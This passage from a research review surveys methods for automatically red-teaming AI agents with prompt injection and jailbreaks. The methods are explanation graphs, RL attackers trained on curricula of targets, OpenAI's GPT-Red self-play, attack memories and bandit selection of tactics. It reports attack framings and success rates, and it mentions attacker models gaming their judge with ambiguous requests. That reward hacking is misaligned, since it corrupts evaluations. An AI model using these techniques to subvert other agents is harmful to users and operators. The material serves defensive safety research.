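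Transfer from DTap to AgentDyn was almost absent. On DeepSeek, DTap's concepts broke one AgentDyn case out of 56, while AgentDyn's own broke 21. The researchers suggest that some DTap concepts depend on services that keep their state between steps, which suits AgentDyn's tasks less well. AgentDyn is also much harder to break, which may explain the difference between the two directions, since attacks that worked on resistant targets transferred best in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Testing only the DTap concepts that don't depend on stored state would help separate the two explanations.

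The 53.7% success rate on AgentHazard is high for borrowed concepts, but replaying AgentHazard's own attacks worked 65.2% of the time on the same models and harness.

### Do campaigns find the same explanations?

If explanations describe general weaknesses, separate campaigns should produce similar explanations. The researchers sorted the 117 concepts into eight families, such as claimed authorisation and harm split across steps. Claimed authorisation appeared in 15 of the 18 campaigns.

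Overlap between two campaigns is the number of families they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. It averaged 0.51 for campaigns on the same benchmark and model but different harnesses, 0.50 when only the model changed, and 0.28 when the benchmark changed. The average campaign found between three and four families, and two random selections of that size from eight would overlap by roughly 0.3. The results therefore suggest that models and harnesses share weaknesses within a benchmark, but the overlap between benchmarks is about what chance would produce.

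The families are also rather loose. Descriptions within a family were only a little more alike than descriptions from different families (average cosine similarity of 0.28 versus 0.22). In the July version, Mao and colleagues counted claimed authorisation in 16 campaigns instead of 15, so the number of campaigns in which a family appears depends somewhat on how the researchers sort the concepts.

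Linking concepts has had mixed results. In tests on MiniMax, attacks that combined two linked concepts succeeded more often than attacks from a single concept on AgentHazard (78.9% vs. 74.4%) and DTap (40.3% vs. 34.2%), but less often on AgentDyn (12.5% vs. 19.6%). The AgentDyn result comes from only 56 cases, so the gap is only four successes.

### What happens without the checks

The researchers ran AHA again with one safeguard removed at a time:

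| Safeguard removed | Average fall in held-out success |
|---|---|
| Falsifier | 13.4 points |
| Critic | 5.8 points |
| Repeated confirmation | 3.9 points |

Without the falsifier, AHA promoted concepts from any attack that the judge scored as a success, whether or not the explanation matched the record. The held-out success rate fell in all 18 settings, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average dropped to 33.6%, close to AutoRISE's 32.8%.

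This is the best evidence that explanations help, and it suggests that the benefit comes mainly from testing them. The weakened version still wrote down reasons for its successes and used the same research models, but it lost most of its advantage.

On AgentHazard with MiniMax under Claude Code, removing the critic barely changed the success rate during discovery (74.0% to 72.5%), but success on held-out cases fell by 17.78 points, from 68 of 90 cases to 52. The number of concepts that broke at least one held-out case fell from ten to seven. The critic checks for repeated variations on one attack, which can keep succeeding during a campaign but produce concepts that cover fewer new situations.

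That example shows the largest effect of the critic in any setting. In three of the 18, AHA did better without it.

Requiring three confirmations before promoting a concept made the least difference. Promoting it after one success lowered the average but improved the result for MiniMax under Codex on two of the three benchmarks.

### Better explanations or a better research model?

AHA may have outperformed the baselines partly because it used different models. It used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for discovery, while most baselines used Qwen 3.7 Max to generate attacks. Mao and colleagues say they chose Qwen because Opus and GPT refused the baselines' prompts.

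To check, the researchers ran AHA with Qwen against DeepSeek under Claude Code. These are the numbers of held-out cases it broke:

| Benchmark | AHA with Opus 4.8 | AHA with Qwen | Best baseline with Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHazard | 77 of 90 | 63 of 90 | 63 of 90 |
| AgentDyn | 21 of 56 | 19 of 56 | 13 of 56 |
| DTap | 58 of 98 | 52 of 98 | 51 of 98 |

With the same model, AHA tied the best baseline on AgentHazard and beat it by one case on DTap. The six-case lead on AgentDyn is more promising, but it would be statistically significant only if AHA broke every case that the baseline broke. Changing the research model reduced AHA's successes on AgentHazard by 14, erasing its entire lead there.

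AutoRISE, the strongest baseline on average, complicates this objection. Its research agent ran on the same models as AHA's, yet AHA beat it by 14.2 points. However, the two versions of the paper give different accounts of which model wrote AutoRISE's attacks, and the controlled run can't resolve the question because it left AutoRISE out.

Another problem is that AHA's attack writer receives each concept's attack template as well as its explanation, and is instructed to choose the concept whose template fits best. The templates could therefore account for much of AHA's success. A useful comparison would give the same writer the templates alone, the explanations alone, both, or neither. Giving it neither would also show how many cases the writer can break without any stored knowledge, which none of these experiments measures.

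The study also leaves open whether explanations make a second search faster, because no campaign started with concepts from an earlier one.

### Using explanations to repair the agent

Knowing the enabling condition can also help developers choose a repair. If an agent fails because it treats a claim of authority as permission, the developer can require separate authorisation before any privileged action. If it fails because each step looks harmless, the developer can compare the combined changes with what the task allows.

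The researchers designed one patch for each of the seven families that occurred on AgentHazard, using only evidence from discovery. They then replayed the held-out attacks from the same starting state, with and without the patches. This tests an explanation more directly than another successful attack would, because it changes the supposed cause and keeps the attack the same.

Each patch reduced the success of its own family's attacks, by an average of 36 points. That average counts spoofed trust signals, a family with nine attacks, as much as harm split across steps, a family with 253. The figures also cover only each patch's effect on its own family. If a patch blocked other families' attacks just as well, it might simply be making the agent more restrictive, and its success would be weak evidence that the explanation was right.

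Applying all the patches together cut the success rate by 41.11 points. The researchers compared the bundle with two of Meta's screening models and a prompt that told the agent to refuse harmful requests:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 540 |
|---|---|
| None | 411 (76.1%) |
| Prompt Guard | 368 (68.1%) |
| Safety prompt | 337 (62.4%) |
| Llama Guard | 267 (49.4%) |
| All patches | 189 (35.0%) |

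The patches used an operator-supplied list of trusted policies and permitted resources, which the other defences didn't have. Llama Guard still did slightly better than the patches in two of the six combinations of model and harness. The results also don't include how often the patched agents completed ordinary tasks, and a strict authorisation check could block legitimate work.

Attacks that presented the task as fiction were the hardest to stop. Even with the patch for that family, they succeeded 78% of the time on Kimi and 58% on DeepSeek. All of these attacks were written before the patches existed, so an attacker who could adapt to the patches would probably succeed more often.

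## Can an attacking model learn from earlier campaigns through training?

A developer can train the attacking model on earlier campaigns instead of giving it written lessons. After each batch of attacks, a training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that attacks like the successful ones become more likely. The next campaign then starts with a model already trained on other targets and tasks.

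### How an attacker learns from reward

The usual method is reinforcement learning. In its simplest version, the reward is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same test case, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attack in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6, and each failure gets about −0.4. The program makes attacks with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group about how to succeed.

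Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group of K attacks is informative is:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained attackers using batch sizes of eight attacks per group and 80 per update.

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Groups of 8 that are informative | Chance of any success among 80 attacks |
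|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 7.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

Their full training run used 99,200 attacks over 1,240 updates. At a success rate of 0.01%, about ten of those attacks would succeed. Yin, Jin and colleagues call this the cold-start problem, in which an attacker that never succeeds against a robust target has no successes to learn from, however long it trains.

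### PISmith: learning from rare successes

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) had already worked on the milder case, in which successes are rare but do occur, in *PISmith*. They found that ordinary training went wrong in two ways. The attacker copied its first few successes so closely that its attacks became nearly identical, and it stopped finding new ones. Even when the attacks stayed varied, the many failures outweighed the few successes.

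PISmith therefore rewards variety whenever the attacker's output becomes too uniform, and it multiplies the advantage of a success by up to about five when successes are scarce. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, an attacker trained the ordinary way succeeded on 5% of attempts. The success rate was 9% with only the extra weight for successes, 57% with only the reward for variety, and 87% with both.

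These are averages over 13 benchmarks, although the attacker had trained on only 100 examples from one of them. Training on 300 examples from three benchmarks raised the average to 99%. This suggests that more varied training data helps, but the second attacker also had three times as many examples.

PISmith can't solve the cold-start problem, because multiplying an advantage of zero by five still gives zero. When Yin, Jin and colleagues trained a PISmith attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker never succeeded in their tests.

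### A curriculum of targets

A curriculum is a training sequence that starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones. Yin, Jin and colleagues kept the attack tasks the same and made the targets progressively harder. The attacker began each new stage with the weights from the previous one.

Before each stage, they freeze the attacker and measure its success rate against possible next targets. They then choose the most robust target against which it succeeds at least occasionally. This check takes far less compute than a training stage in which the attacker never succeeds.

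The attacker was a small model with four billion parameters. It trained on 180 GitHub tasks from AgentDyn, and the researchers tested it on all 560 of the benchmark's cases:

| Training sequence | Tested on | Success per attempt | Cases broken in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna only | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| Terra only | Terra | 0% | 0% |
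| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

Another baseline, RL-Hammer, trains against an easy target and a hard one at the same time. It also scored zero on both Luna and Terra.

A few early successes were enough for the attacker to learn from training on Terra. In tests before that stage, the attacker trained on GPT-5-nano alone failed in all 1,800 attempts on Terra. Its true success rate could still have been as high as about 0.17%, but even then only about one in 75 groups of eight attempts would have been informative. After the Luna stage, it succeeded on 1.9% of attempts, or about 34 times, all on 11 of the 180 tasks. Training on Terra then raised the share of tasks it broke within ten attempts from 6.1% to 58.3%.

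The 45.0% in the table includes the training tasks. On shopping and daily life, the two domains the attacker hadn't trained on, it still broke about 39% of cases on Terra, up from zero.

Yin, Jin and colleagues also compared what attackers from different stages wrote for one test case. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini ordered the agent to abandon the user's task, which worked on that model but openly contradicted the user. Later attackers presented the harmful action as a step in the user's task. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests why some easy targets are poor preparation. Attackers may learn tactics from them that fail against robust targets.

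Direct training doesn't always fail against Luna. Shilov and colleagues used RL-Hammer to train an attacker that succeeded on 36% of held-out goals from the InjecAgent benchmark. An InjecAgent attack succeeds if the agent's next action calls the attacker's chosen tool, whereas AgentDyn requires the agent to complete the attacker's task. Shilov and colleagues also paired Luna with a different easy target during training. Whether an attacker faces a cold start therefore depends on the task and the training set-up as well as the target.

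### Using the trained attacker on new targets

Yin, Jin and colleagues next tested the Terra attacker on six models it had never trained against. It received no feedback from these models and wrote ten attacks per case.

| New target | Success per attempt | Cases broken in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with the SecOPD defence | 49.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% |
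| Muse Spark 1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.6% | 21.8% |

The same small model without training broke no cases on five of these targets and 0.2% on Muse Spark, so this attacker's success clearly came from training. But the untrained model is a weak baseline, since it broke no cases even on the DeepSeek model, where the trained attacker broke nearly all of them. The researchers didn't test a larger model with a strategy library, which might have done much better.

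Transfer was often weaker when the kind of task changed along with the target. Against GPT-6-Luna, the attacker succeeded in 80% of GitHub cases but only 15% of shopping cases. Against Terra on AgentDojo, a separate benchmark, it succeeded in 29.9% of cases overall, with rates from 17.7% on office tasks to 91.4% on Slack tasks.

An attacker's trained weights can also be the starting point for more training. Further training against Muse Spark 1.2 raised the share of cases broken on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%. Without training on Muse Spark 1.3, a later version that Meta describes as more resistant, the resulting attacker broke 73.9% of cases on it, compared with 22.0% for the attacker whose training had stopped at Terra. This kind of reuse would help a developer who updates models often. However, the researchers didn't build a fresh curriculum for Muse Spark, so the experiment doesn't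 show how much training they saved by starting from the Terra attacker.

Shilov and colleagues provide an independent test of which targets make good training partners. They trained attackers against GPT-OSS-20B, against two defended versions of it, and against GPT-5.6-Luna. One defence, SecAlign, trains the model to ignore planted instructions. The other, Heads of Security (HoS), changes how much attention the model pays to untrusted text. The table shows success rates on 100 held-out goals:

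| Attacker trained mainly against | GPT-OSS-20B | With SecAlign | With HoS | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with SecAlign | 97% | 85% | 10% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with HoS | 89% | 46% | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 87% | 31% | 2% | 36% |

Every attacker could break the undefended model, but only the one trained on Luna did well against Luna. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena showed the same asymmetry, with attacks developed against robust models transferring best.

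The attacker trained against HoS, the most robust training target, did worse on HoS than the attacker trained against SecAlign. Shilov and colleagues think the HoS-trained attacker had too few successes to learn from, since only 3.2% of its attacks worked during training. The difference is just seven goals in 100, but it fits the curriculum's rule of choosing a robust target that the attacker can still sometimes break.

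Transfer can also fail completely. A similar attacker trained against SecAlign achieved 91% of goals against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but none against Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5. None of the six new targets in *Climbing the Hill* was a Claude model, so the paper's results may overstate how widely its attacker works.

### GPT-Red: training against many defenders

GPT-Red is an attacking model that OpenAI built for internal use and announced in July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started with the weights of GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, and trained the attacker against a range of OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 itself. They used about as much compute as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

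GPT-Red learns through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. Its opponents are a collection of separate defender models. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier design in which one model alternates between attacking and defending.

Each round starts with a task, a defender, an attack goal and one place that the attacker may edit, such as an email or a search result. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and study the responses before it submits a final attack. It earns a reward if that attack succeeds and follows the editing rules. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. The program then updates both models.

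Self-play creates a curriculum automatically because the defenders get harder to break as the attacker improves. In smaller experiments, the attacker's success rate dipped when a defender learned to resist one strategy, and the attacker then switched to others.

Having many defenders also mattered, because an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine defenders, then replayed each attack that had worked on one defender against the other eight. The attacks didn't always work. The researchers infer that the attacker had learned to probe each model for its particular weaknesses. If so, GPT-Red mainly brings skill at searching to a new target, and that skill can transfer even when the attacks themselves don't.

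OpenAI tested GPT-Red on unfamiliar tasks by recreating the Arena's scenarios with GPT-5.1 as the target. The company's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

The 13% human figure may be a success rate per attack, since Wallace and colleagues describe it as an average ASR. It is probably not the share of scenarios that people eventually broke. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks per scenario for each model, and they had 109 from GPT-5.1, so participants must have broken it in at least 13 of the 41 scenarios, or 32%. If the 13% is a rate per attack, the comparison is between single human attempts and a search with many tries. OpenAI's copy may also cover a different set of scenarios.

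GPT-5.5 is a better baseline because GPT-Red started from the same weights. With one attack and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human attacks. It improved when it could test drafts, but GPT-Red still succeeded more often with the same number of queries.

GPT-Red also attacked a real agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its goals, including cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red had first practised on a close simulation, so the result shows that its attacks can transfer from a simulation to the live system. It doesn't show that GPT-Red could break an unfamiliar agent at the first attempt.

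### Ten scenarios in sequence

One test of GPT-Red comes close to combining trained weights with notes from earlier attempts. GPT-Red had to make OpenAI's Codex coding agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, leak data in ten held-out scenarios. GPT-Red worked through all ten in one session, choosing which to attack next and carrying lessons from one attempt to another. The test used a different harness from the one used in training.

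Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with a frozen GPT-5.5 in the same harness, running each three times from a fresh start. They counted how many scenarios each attacker broke as it used more tokens. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to break harder ones.

Both attackers could carry lessons forward, so this comparison can show the effect of training but not the effect of the lessons. Measuring the lessons would take two more sets of runs, in which each attacker loses its notes after every scenario. Suppose GPT-Red broke nine scenarios and GPT-5.5 broke six (these numbers are invented). The missing runs could lead to very different conclusions:

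| Attacker | With lessons | Without lessons, case 1 | Without lessons, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

In the first case, the lessons add nothing and training accounts for the whole difference. In the second, the lessons add three scenarios for GPT-Red and one for GPT-5.5, so the main benefit of training is that GPT-Red uses the lessons better. The published test result fits both cases.

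The rising totals don't answer the question either, because an attacker with no memory would also break more scenarios as it spent more tokens. Each attacker also chose its own order, so it could leave the hard scenarios until last, which would hide any gain in speed from the lessons. A fairer test would use the same random orders for every attacker.

Even the effect of training is somewhat uncertain. The comparison covered only ten scenarios and one target, and repeating the runs doesn't make the scenarios more varied. GPT-Red may have trained against GPT-5.4 mini, in which case only the scenarios were new. GPT-5.5 may also have refused to write some attacks, since Mao and colleagues found that GPT models refused some red-teaming prompts. Still, the two attackers began with the same weights and used the same harness, so the result is good evidence that GPT-Red's training helped on new scenarios.

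### Weights compared with written memory

Training takes much more querying and computing at the start. Shilov and colleagues' training run used 99,200 attacks, compared with the roughly 60,000 queries that Zhou, Wu and colleagues estimated for building AutoDAN-Turbo's library, and GPT-Red needed far more computing than either. Yin, Jin and colleagues couldn't afford a training stage against GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, although their Terra attacker already succeeded in 7.3% of cases against it. But once trained, a small attacker can write an attack for a new case in one go.

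Written memory also has an advantage when every attack fails. SIR learns from the agent's stated reasons for refusing, whereas training with rewards of 0 and 1 discards them. A developer facing a very robust target could therefore use written lessons to get the first few successes and then start training, though none of these studies tried this.

Training can also happen during an attack, so the gap in speed can change. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes a system that updates the attacker's weights while the attacker works on each harmful request. With 120 samples per request, the system's average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for repeated sampling.

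Weights are also harder to inspect than written lessons. Yin, Jin and colleagues had to compare attacks from different versions of their attackers to find out what the attackers had learned. Such comparisons reveal habits, but a tester may miss one that appears only on certain targets.

Attackers can learn to exploit the program that judges their attacks, and training makes such tricks harder to remove. Wallace and colleagues found that their attackers commonly used ambiguous requests that made the judge record a violation. A reviewer could spot and delete such a trick in a written library. A developer with a trained attacker has to fix the reward and train again, or go back to a saved copy and lose everything learned since. The system in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) merges each round's changes into the attacker's weights before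 the next round, so there is no separate entry to remove.

Unlike adding entries to a library, training an attacker further can overwrite its old skills. The evidence on forgetting is mixed. Training on Terra slightly improved the *Climbing the Hill* attacker's results on Luna, from 87.5% to 93.8% of cases. In self-play, later versions of OpenAI's attacker were generally better than earlier ones at breaking both old and new defenders. But Wallace and colleagues report, without publishing the results, that when only the attacker trained, it did worse on defenders outside its training and was more likely to repeat one kind of attack.

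Self-play may not prevent this narrowing for long. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), updating the defender delayed the loss of variety, but by the 24th iteration the attackers were about equally narrow with or without the updates. A developer could guard against this by saving successful attacks from every stage and regularly checking whether the current attacker can still produce each kind.

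## Does earlier experience make later discovery faster?

Developers who keep an attack library or a trained attacker hope the next campaign will take less work. Most experiments so far have measured how often attacks succeeded, but an attacker can have a high success rate without being quick.

### Success rate and speed

Suppose a tester allows 150 attempts per case. If attempts are independent, an attacker that succeeds on 3% of attempts breaks 99% of cases, and one that succeeds on 30% breaks practically all. Their ASRs are nearly the same, but the first attacker needs about 33 attempts per success and the second about three.

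Two other measures capture speed better: the number of attempts needed to get the first finding (or their cost), and the number of distinct findings per unit of budget. The first matters to a developer who wants to know quickly whether an update is unsafe, and the second to one who wants a list of faults to repair. A warm start can improve one without the other, since an attacker that replays an old trick may succeed at once and then find nothing else.

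Anyone reporting an average number of attempts must also state how failures are counted. Suppose two attackers face the same ten cases, with up to ten attempts on each. Attacker X breaks two easy cases in three attempts each and fails on the rest. Attacker Y breaks the same two cases in three attempts each, plus four harder ones in nine attempts each. Y breaks three times as many cases and uses fewer attempts in total (82, compared with 86). But if the average includes only successes, X looks faster, with three attempts per success compared with seven for Y.

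Xiong and colleagues compared SIR and MUZZLE, two systems that adapt their attacks to the agent's behaviour. Over the cases that each system eventually broke, SIR needed roughly half as many runs of the agent as MUZZLE. They point out that MUZZLE's successes were mostly on easy cases, so the comparison probably favours MUZZLE. The count also leaves out the extra model calls that MUZZLE makes before each run. However, the experiment didn't vary what either system knew at the start.

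Few experiments vary how much experience an attacker brings from earlier campaigns. AutoRedTeamer needed 16 queries with its memory and 24 without, but it built that memory during the same campaign. AHA started every campaign with an empty graph, and in GPT-Red's ten-scenario test both attackers could carry lessons forward.

### When do stored attacks save attempts?

To see what a warm start has to achieve, suppose a cold search succeeds with probability p on each attempt, so it takes 1/p attempts on average. A warm search first tries m stored attacks, each with probability q of working, and switches to the cold search if they all fail.

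The tester always makes the first replay, makes the second with probability 1 − q, the third with probability (1 − q)^2, and so on. The average number of replays is the sum of these probabilities:

1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)^(m − 1) = (1 − (1 − q)^m) ÷ q

All m replays fail with probability (1 − q)^m, and the cold search then adds 1/p attempts. On average, the warm search therefore takes:

(1 − (1 − q)^m) ÷ q + (1 − q)^m ÷ p

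Subtracting this from 1/p gives the number of attempts saved:

(1 − (1 − q)^m) × (1/p − 1/q)

The first factor is always positive, so the warm search is faster only if q is greater than p. The number of stored attacks affects the size of the gain or loss, but not its sign.

For example, a search that starts from scratch and succeeds on 0.5% of attempts takes 200 attempts on average. If the tester first replays 40 stored attacks that each work 2% of the time, the average falls to about 117. If each stored attack works only 0.1% of the time, the average rises to about 231.

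In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants succeeded on 0.5% of their attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, and attacks found on other models worked on it at most 1.7% of the time. At a 1.7% success rate, replaying 40 of those attacks first would cut the average number of attempts needed for one success from 200 to about 130. But attacks found on Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus, so replaying 40 of those would add 40 attempts. The tester therefore needs some idea of which stored attacks are likely to work on the new target.

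The formula assumes that the stored attacks succeed or fail independently, so it can miss cases where replaying them slows the search. Suppose all 40 attacks exploit the same weakness, which only one new target in ten has. Each attack works 20% of the time on those targets and never on the others. The average success rate is still 2%, but the warm search now takes about 217 attempts on average, more than the cold search, because all 40 replays fail on nine targets in ten. Stopping after five failed replays would lower the average to about 191. Starting with a small, varied set of old attacks is therefore safer than starting with a long list of similar ones.

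The formula also counts any success as a finding, even if a replay only confirms that the new target has a weakness the developer already knows about. That confirmation is useful before a release, but a developer looking for new weaknesses still has to run the full cold search.

### Faster search on the same target

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring speed directly. Its system, MemoAttack, writes jailbreak prompts for chat models. MemoAttack keeps a memory of named attack methods and records how often each one made progress and how often it succeeded.

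At each step, MemoAttack reuses a stored method, adapts one or invents a new one. To choose among stored methods, it gives each a random score drawn from the range of success rates that the method's record supports, then adjusts the score for how well the method suits the current request. A method with a short record has a wide range, so it sometimes scores highly and gets tried. MemoAttack puts new methods through a trial period. It removes methods that stop working from the regular pool but occasionally retests them.

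MemoAttack first searched without this memory until it had broken 50 requests, then turned the most useful rewrites into its first stored methods. Zhang and colleagues next tested it on 150 other requests against Qwen3.5, allowing up to 80 attempts per request, and repeated the test with parts of the memory removed. The last column of the table is derived from their figures.

| Version | Requests broken | Attempts per success | Attempts per request, including failures | Requests broken per 1,000 attempts |
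|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 140 of 150 | 12.1 | 16.6 | 56 |
| Reuse only, no new methods | 129 of 150 | 19.5 | 28.0 | 31 |
| Stored methods chosen at random | 118 of 150 | 26.0 | 37.5 | 21 |
| No memory | 108 of 150 | 25.4 | 40.7 | 18 |

Memory made the search much faster by every measure. With a limit of 20 attempts per request, the full system would have broken 90% of requests, compared with 21% for the version without memory. Choosing stored methods at random gave little benefit, so most of the gain depends on picking the right method for the situation.

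Zhang and colleagues report that the start-up phase took 1,145 attempts. The full system used about 24 fewer attempts per request than the version without memory, so it would make up for the start-up attempts after about 48 requests.

The figure of 1,145 may be too low, though, because it may leave out attempts on requests that the start-up phase failed to break. It averages 23 attempts for each of the 50 successes, close to the 25 that the version without memory needed on requests it broke. That version also made 80 attempts on each of the 42 requests, out of 150, that it failed to break. With the same failure rate, the start-up phase would have taken about 2,800 attempts, and the memory would have saved that many after about 117 requests. By either estimate, building the memory reduced the total number of attempts for a test of 150 requests.

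The search also kept getting faster. Over a sequence of 400 requests, the average fell from 19.7 attempts per request in the first 50 to 10.9 in the last 50. Zhang and colleagues had shuffled the requests, so the drop probably didn't occur because later requests were easier.

Most of this speed may come from a single fictional framing. In a log covering 232 requests, methods derived from that framing account for 169 of the 294 successes credited to stored methods. If the framing exploits one weakness in Qwen3.5, the stored methods exploited that weakness repeatedly and exposed few others.

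All of these requests came from one benchmark, and the memory was built and used on the same target model. Zhang and colleagues leave transfer between targets, including negative transfer, to future work. Their results are good evidence that memory speeds up the later part of a campaign, but they don't show whether it speeds up the next campaign.

The time a memory can save also depends on how long the search takes without it. RedCodeAgent's overall success rate barely changed when Guo and colleagues filled its memory with earlier successes. In their main test on the same agent, 91.1% of successful attacks took four steps or fewer, counting both the attacker's tool calls and its queries to the target. Earlier experience could save at most two or three steps in most of those cases.

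### ASPIRE: remembering search decisions

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) searches for indirect prompt injections in agents and is designed to carry experience from one run to the next. It stores findings about the current target separately from the lessons of earlier runs.

ASPIRE records what it knows about the current target in a behaviour graph. Before attacking, it reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and maps the routes by which outside content could lead to harm. For the calendar assistant, one route would run from an invitation to the tool that reads the calendar, then to the model's planning, and then to the tool that sends email. After each test, ASPIRE marks the links along the route as supported, blocked, conditional or saturated (already tested enough).

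He and colleagues illustrate the graph with a similar agent. The agent read the planted calendar text in all four tests and then sent an email in two of them. A confirmation step blocked one route, and ASPIRE had not yet tested another route that led to the agent's long-term memory. This record shows testers where each attack stopped and what remains to be tried.

Two language-model planners, which He and colleagues call experts, use the graph to choose tests. The Explore expert looks for kinds of harm that ASPIRE hasn't yet confirmed. The Exploit expert checks whether confirmed attacks also work through other routes or with other methods. Each expert proposes up to eight tests in each of eight rounds, so a run contains at most 128 tests. Another model then writes the planted text and an ordinary user request that will lead the agent to read it.

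ASPIRE stores lessons from earlier runs in a strategy memory, which contains advice on how to search rather than attacks to replay. To write an entry, it looks through a run for turning points, decisions after which the search advanced, changed direction or stalled. The entry records the type of decision, whether it helped, when the lesson applies, what happened and what to do next. The lesson in one entry is that when an agent has read the planted text and explicitly refused, the attacker should try a different location before rewording the text.

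Before each planning decision, ASPIRE retrieves memory entries that fit the current situation and checks them against evidence from the new target. If they conflict, it weakens or suppresses the advice. For example, the memory may contain advice against trying more methods where the agent has refused several times. If one method has made partial progress there on the current target, ASPIRE can finish comparing methods before moving on.

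Checks like this are needed because a lesson can be worded too strongly. The entry about refusals describes the success rate as near zero, citing 23 failures in 23 tests in a Slack workspace and 14 failures in 22 tests in a banking application. But eight of the banking tests did not fail, although some of those may have been only partial successes.

To measure what the memory adds, He and colleagues ran ASPIRE with and without it, using four attacker models against an agent based on Gemini 3.7 Flash. These are the shares of tests that caused the intended harm:

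| Attacker model | AgentDojo, without and with memory | AgentDyn, without and with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 45.0%, 52.4% | 32.2%, 37.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 18.4%, 26.5% | 33.8%, 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 19.3%, 25.9% | 18.4%, 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18.4%, 23.9% | 24.3%, 32.1% |
| Average gain | 6.9 points | 7.1 points |

The gains are similar in size across all eight comparisons, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though He and colleagues report no repeated runs. It's much less clear what kind of reuse produced the gains, because the paper and its appendices never list the earlier runs or targets that supplied the memory. The sample entry cites results from Slack and banking, both of which AgentDojo tests. If the memory came from runs on the same agents, the gains reflect the benefit of testing a familiar target again.

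Some of the gain could also come from learning within a run. He and colleagues describe a memory that carries lessons between runs, but their pseudocode also updates it during a run, after each successful test. They could separate learning within a run from learning between runs by building the memory on AgentDojo alone, freezing it, and testing it on AgentDyn with a different model behind the agent.

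He and colleagues also didn't measure how many attempts the first finding took. The memory probably made little difference to that number, at least with the strongest attacker. If tests were independent, the first success would take an average of 2.2 tests at a success rate of 45.0% and 1.9 tests at 52.4%.

The number of distinct findings would be more informative. He and colleagues define a distinct finding as a unique combination of harm, method and location, and the full system found 96 of them with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the attacker. They don't report how many it found without the memory, so the extra successes could be new vulnerabilities or repeats of old ones.

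Another ASPIRE experiment shows that a higher success rate can come with fewer distinct vulnerabilities. With only the Exploit expert, ASPIRE succeeded on 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. With only the Explore expert, it succeeded on 40.0% and found 81. A memory that pushed the search towards reliable attacks could therefore raise the success rate while reducing the number of distinct vulnerabilities found.

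The paper's cost figures, which range from $0.23 to $2.00 per vulnerability depending on the attacker and benchmark, cover only the full system, so they can't be used to compare the cost per vulnerability with and without memory.

### Learning which ingredients to combine

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, published by Capital One researchers in April 2026, reports a clearer test of reuse on a new target, though with chat models. The system starts with 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics that earlier researchers collected from the internet. In each trial it picks a request and a tactic, and an attacker model combines them into a prompt. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of the roughly 672 million possible pairs. An earlier system, WildTeaming, picks pairs at random.

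Adaptive Instruction Composition picks with a bandit, a rule that shifts trials towards options that have paid off while still trying others. Each trial works as follows:

1. The system draws 500 random combinations of request and tactic.
2. A small neural network, with about 2,200 weights, estimates each combination's chance of success (μ) and the uncertainty of that estimate (σ). The uncertainty is larger for combinations unlike those it has already tried.
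3. The system draws a random score for each combination from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and uses the combination with the highest score.
4. The judge's verdict on the resulting attack becomes training data for the network.

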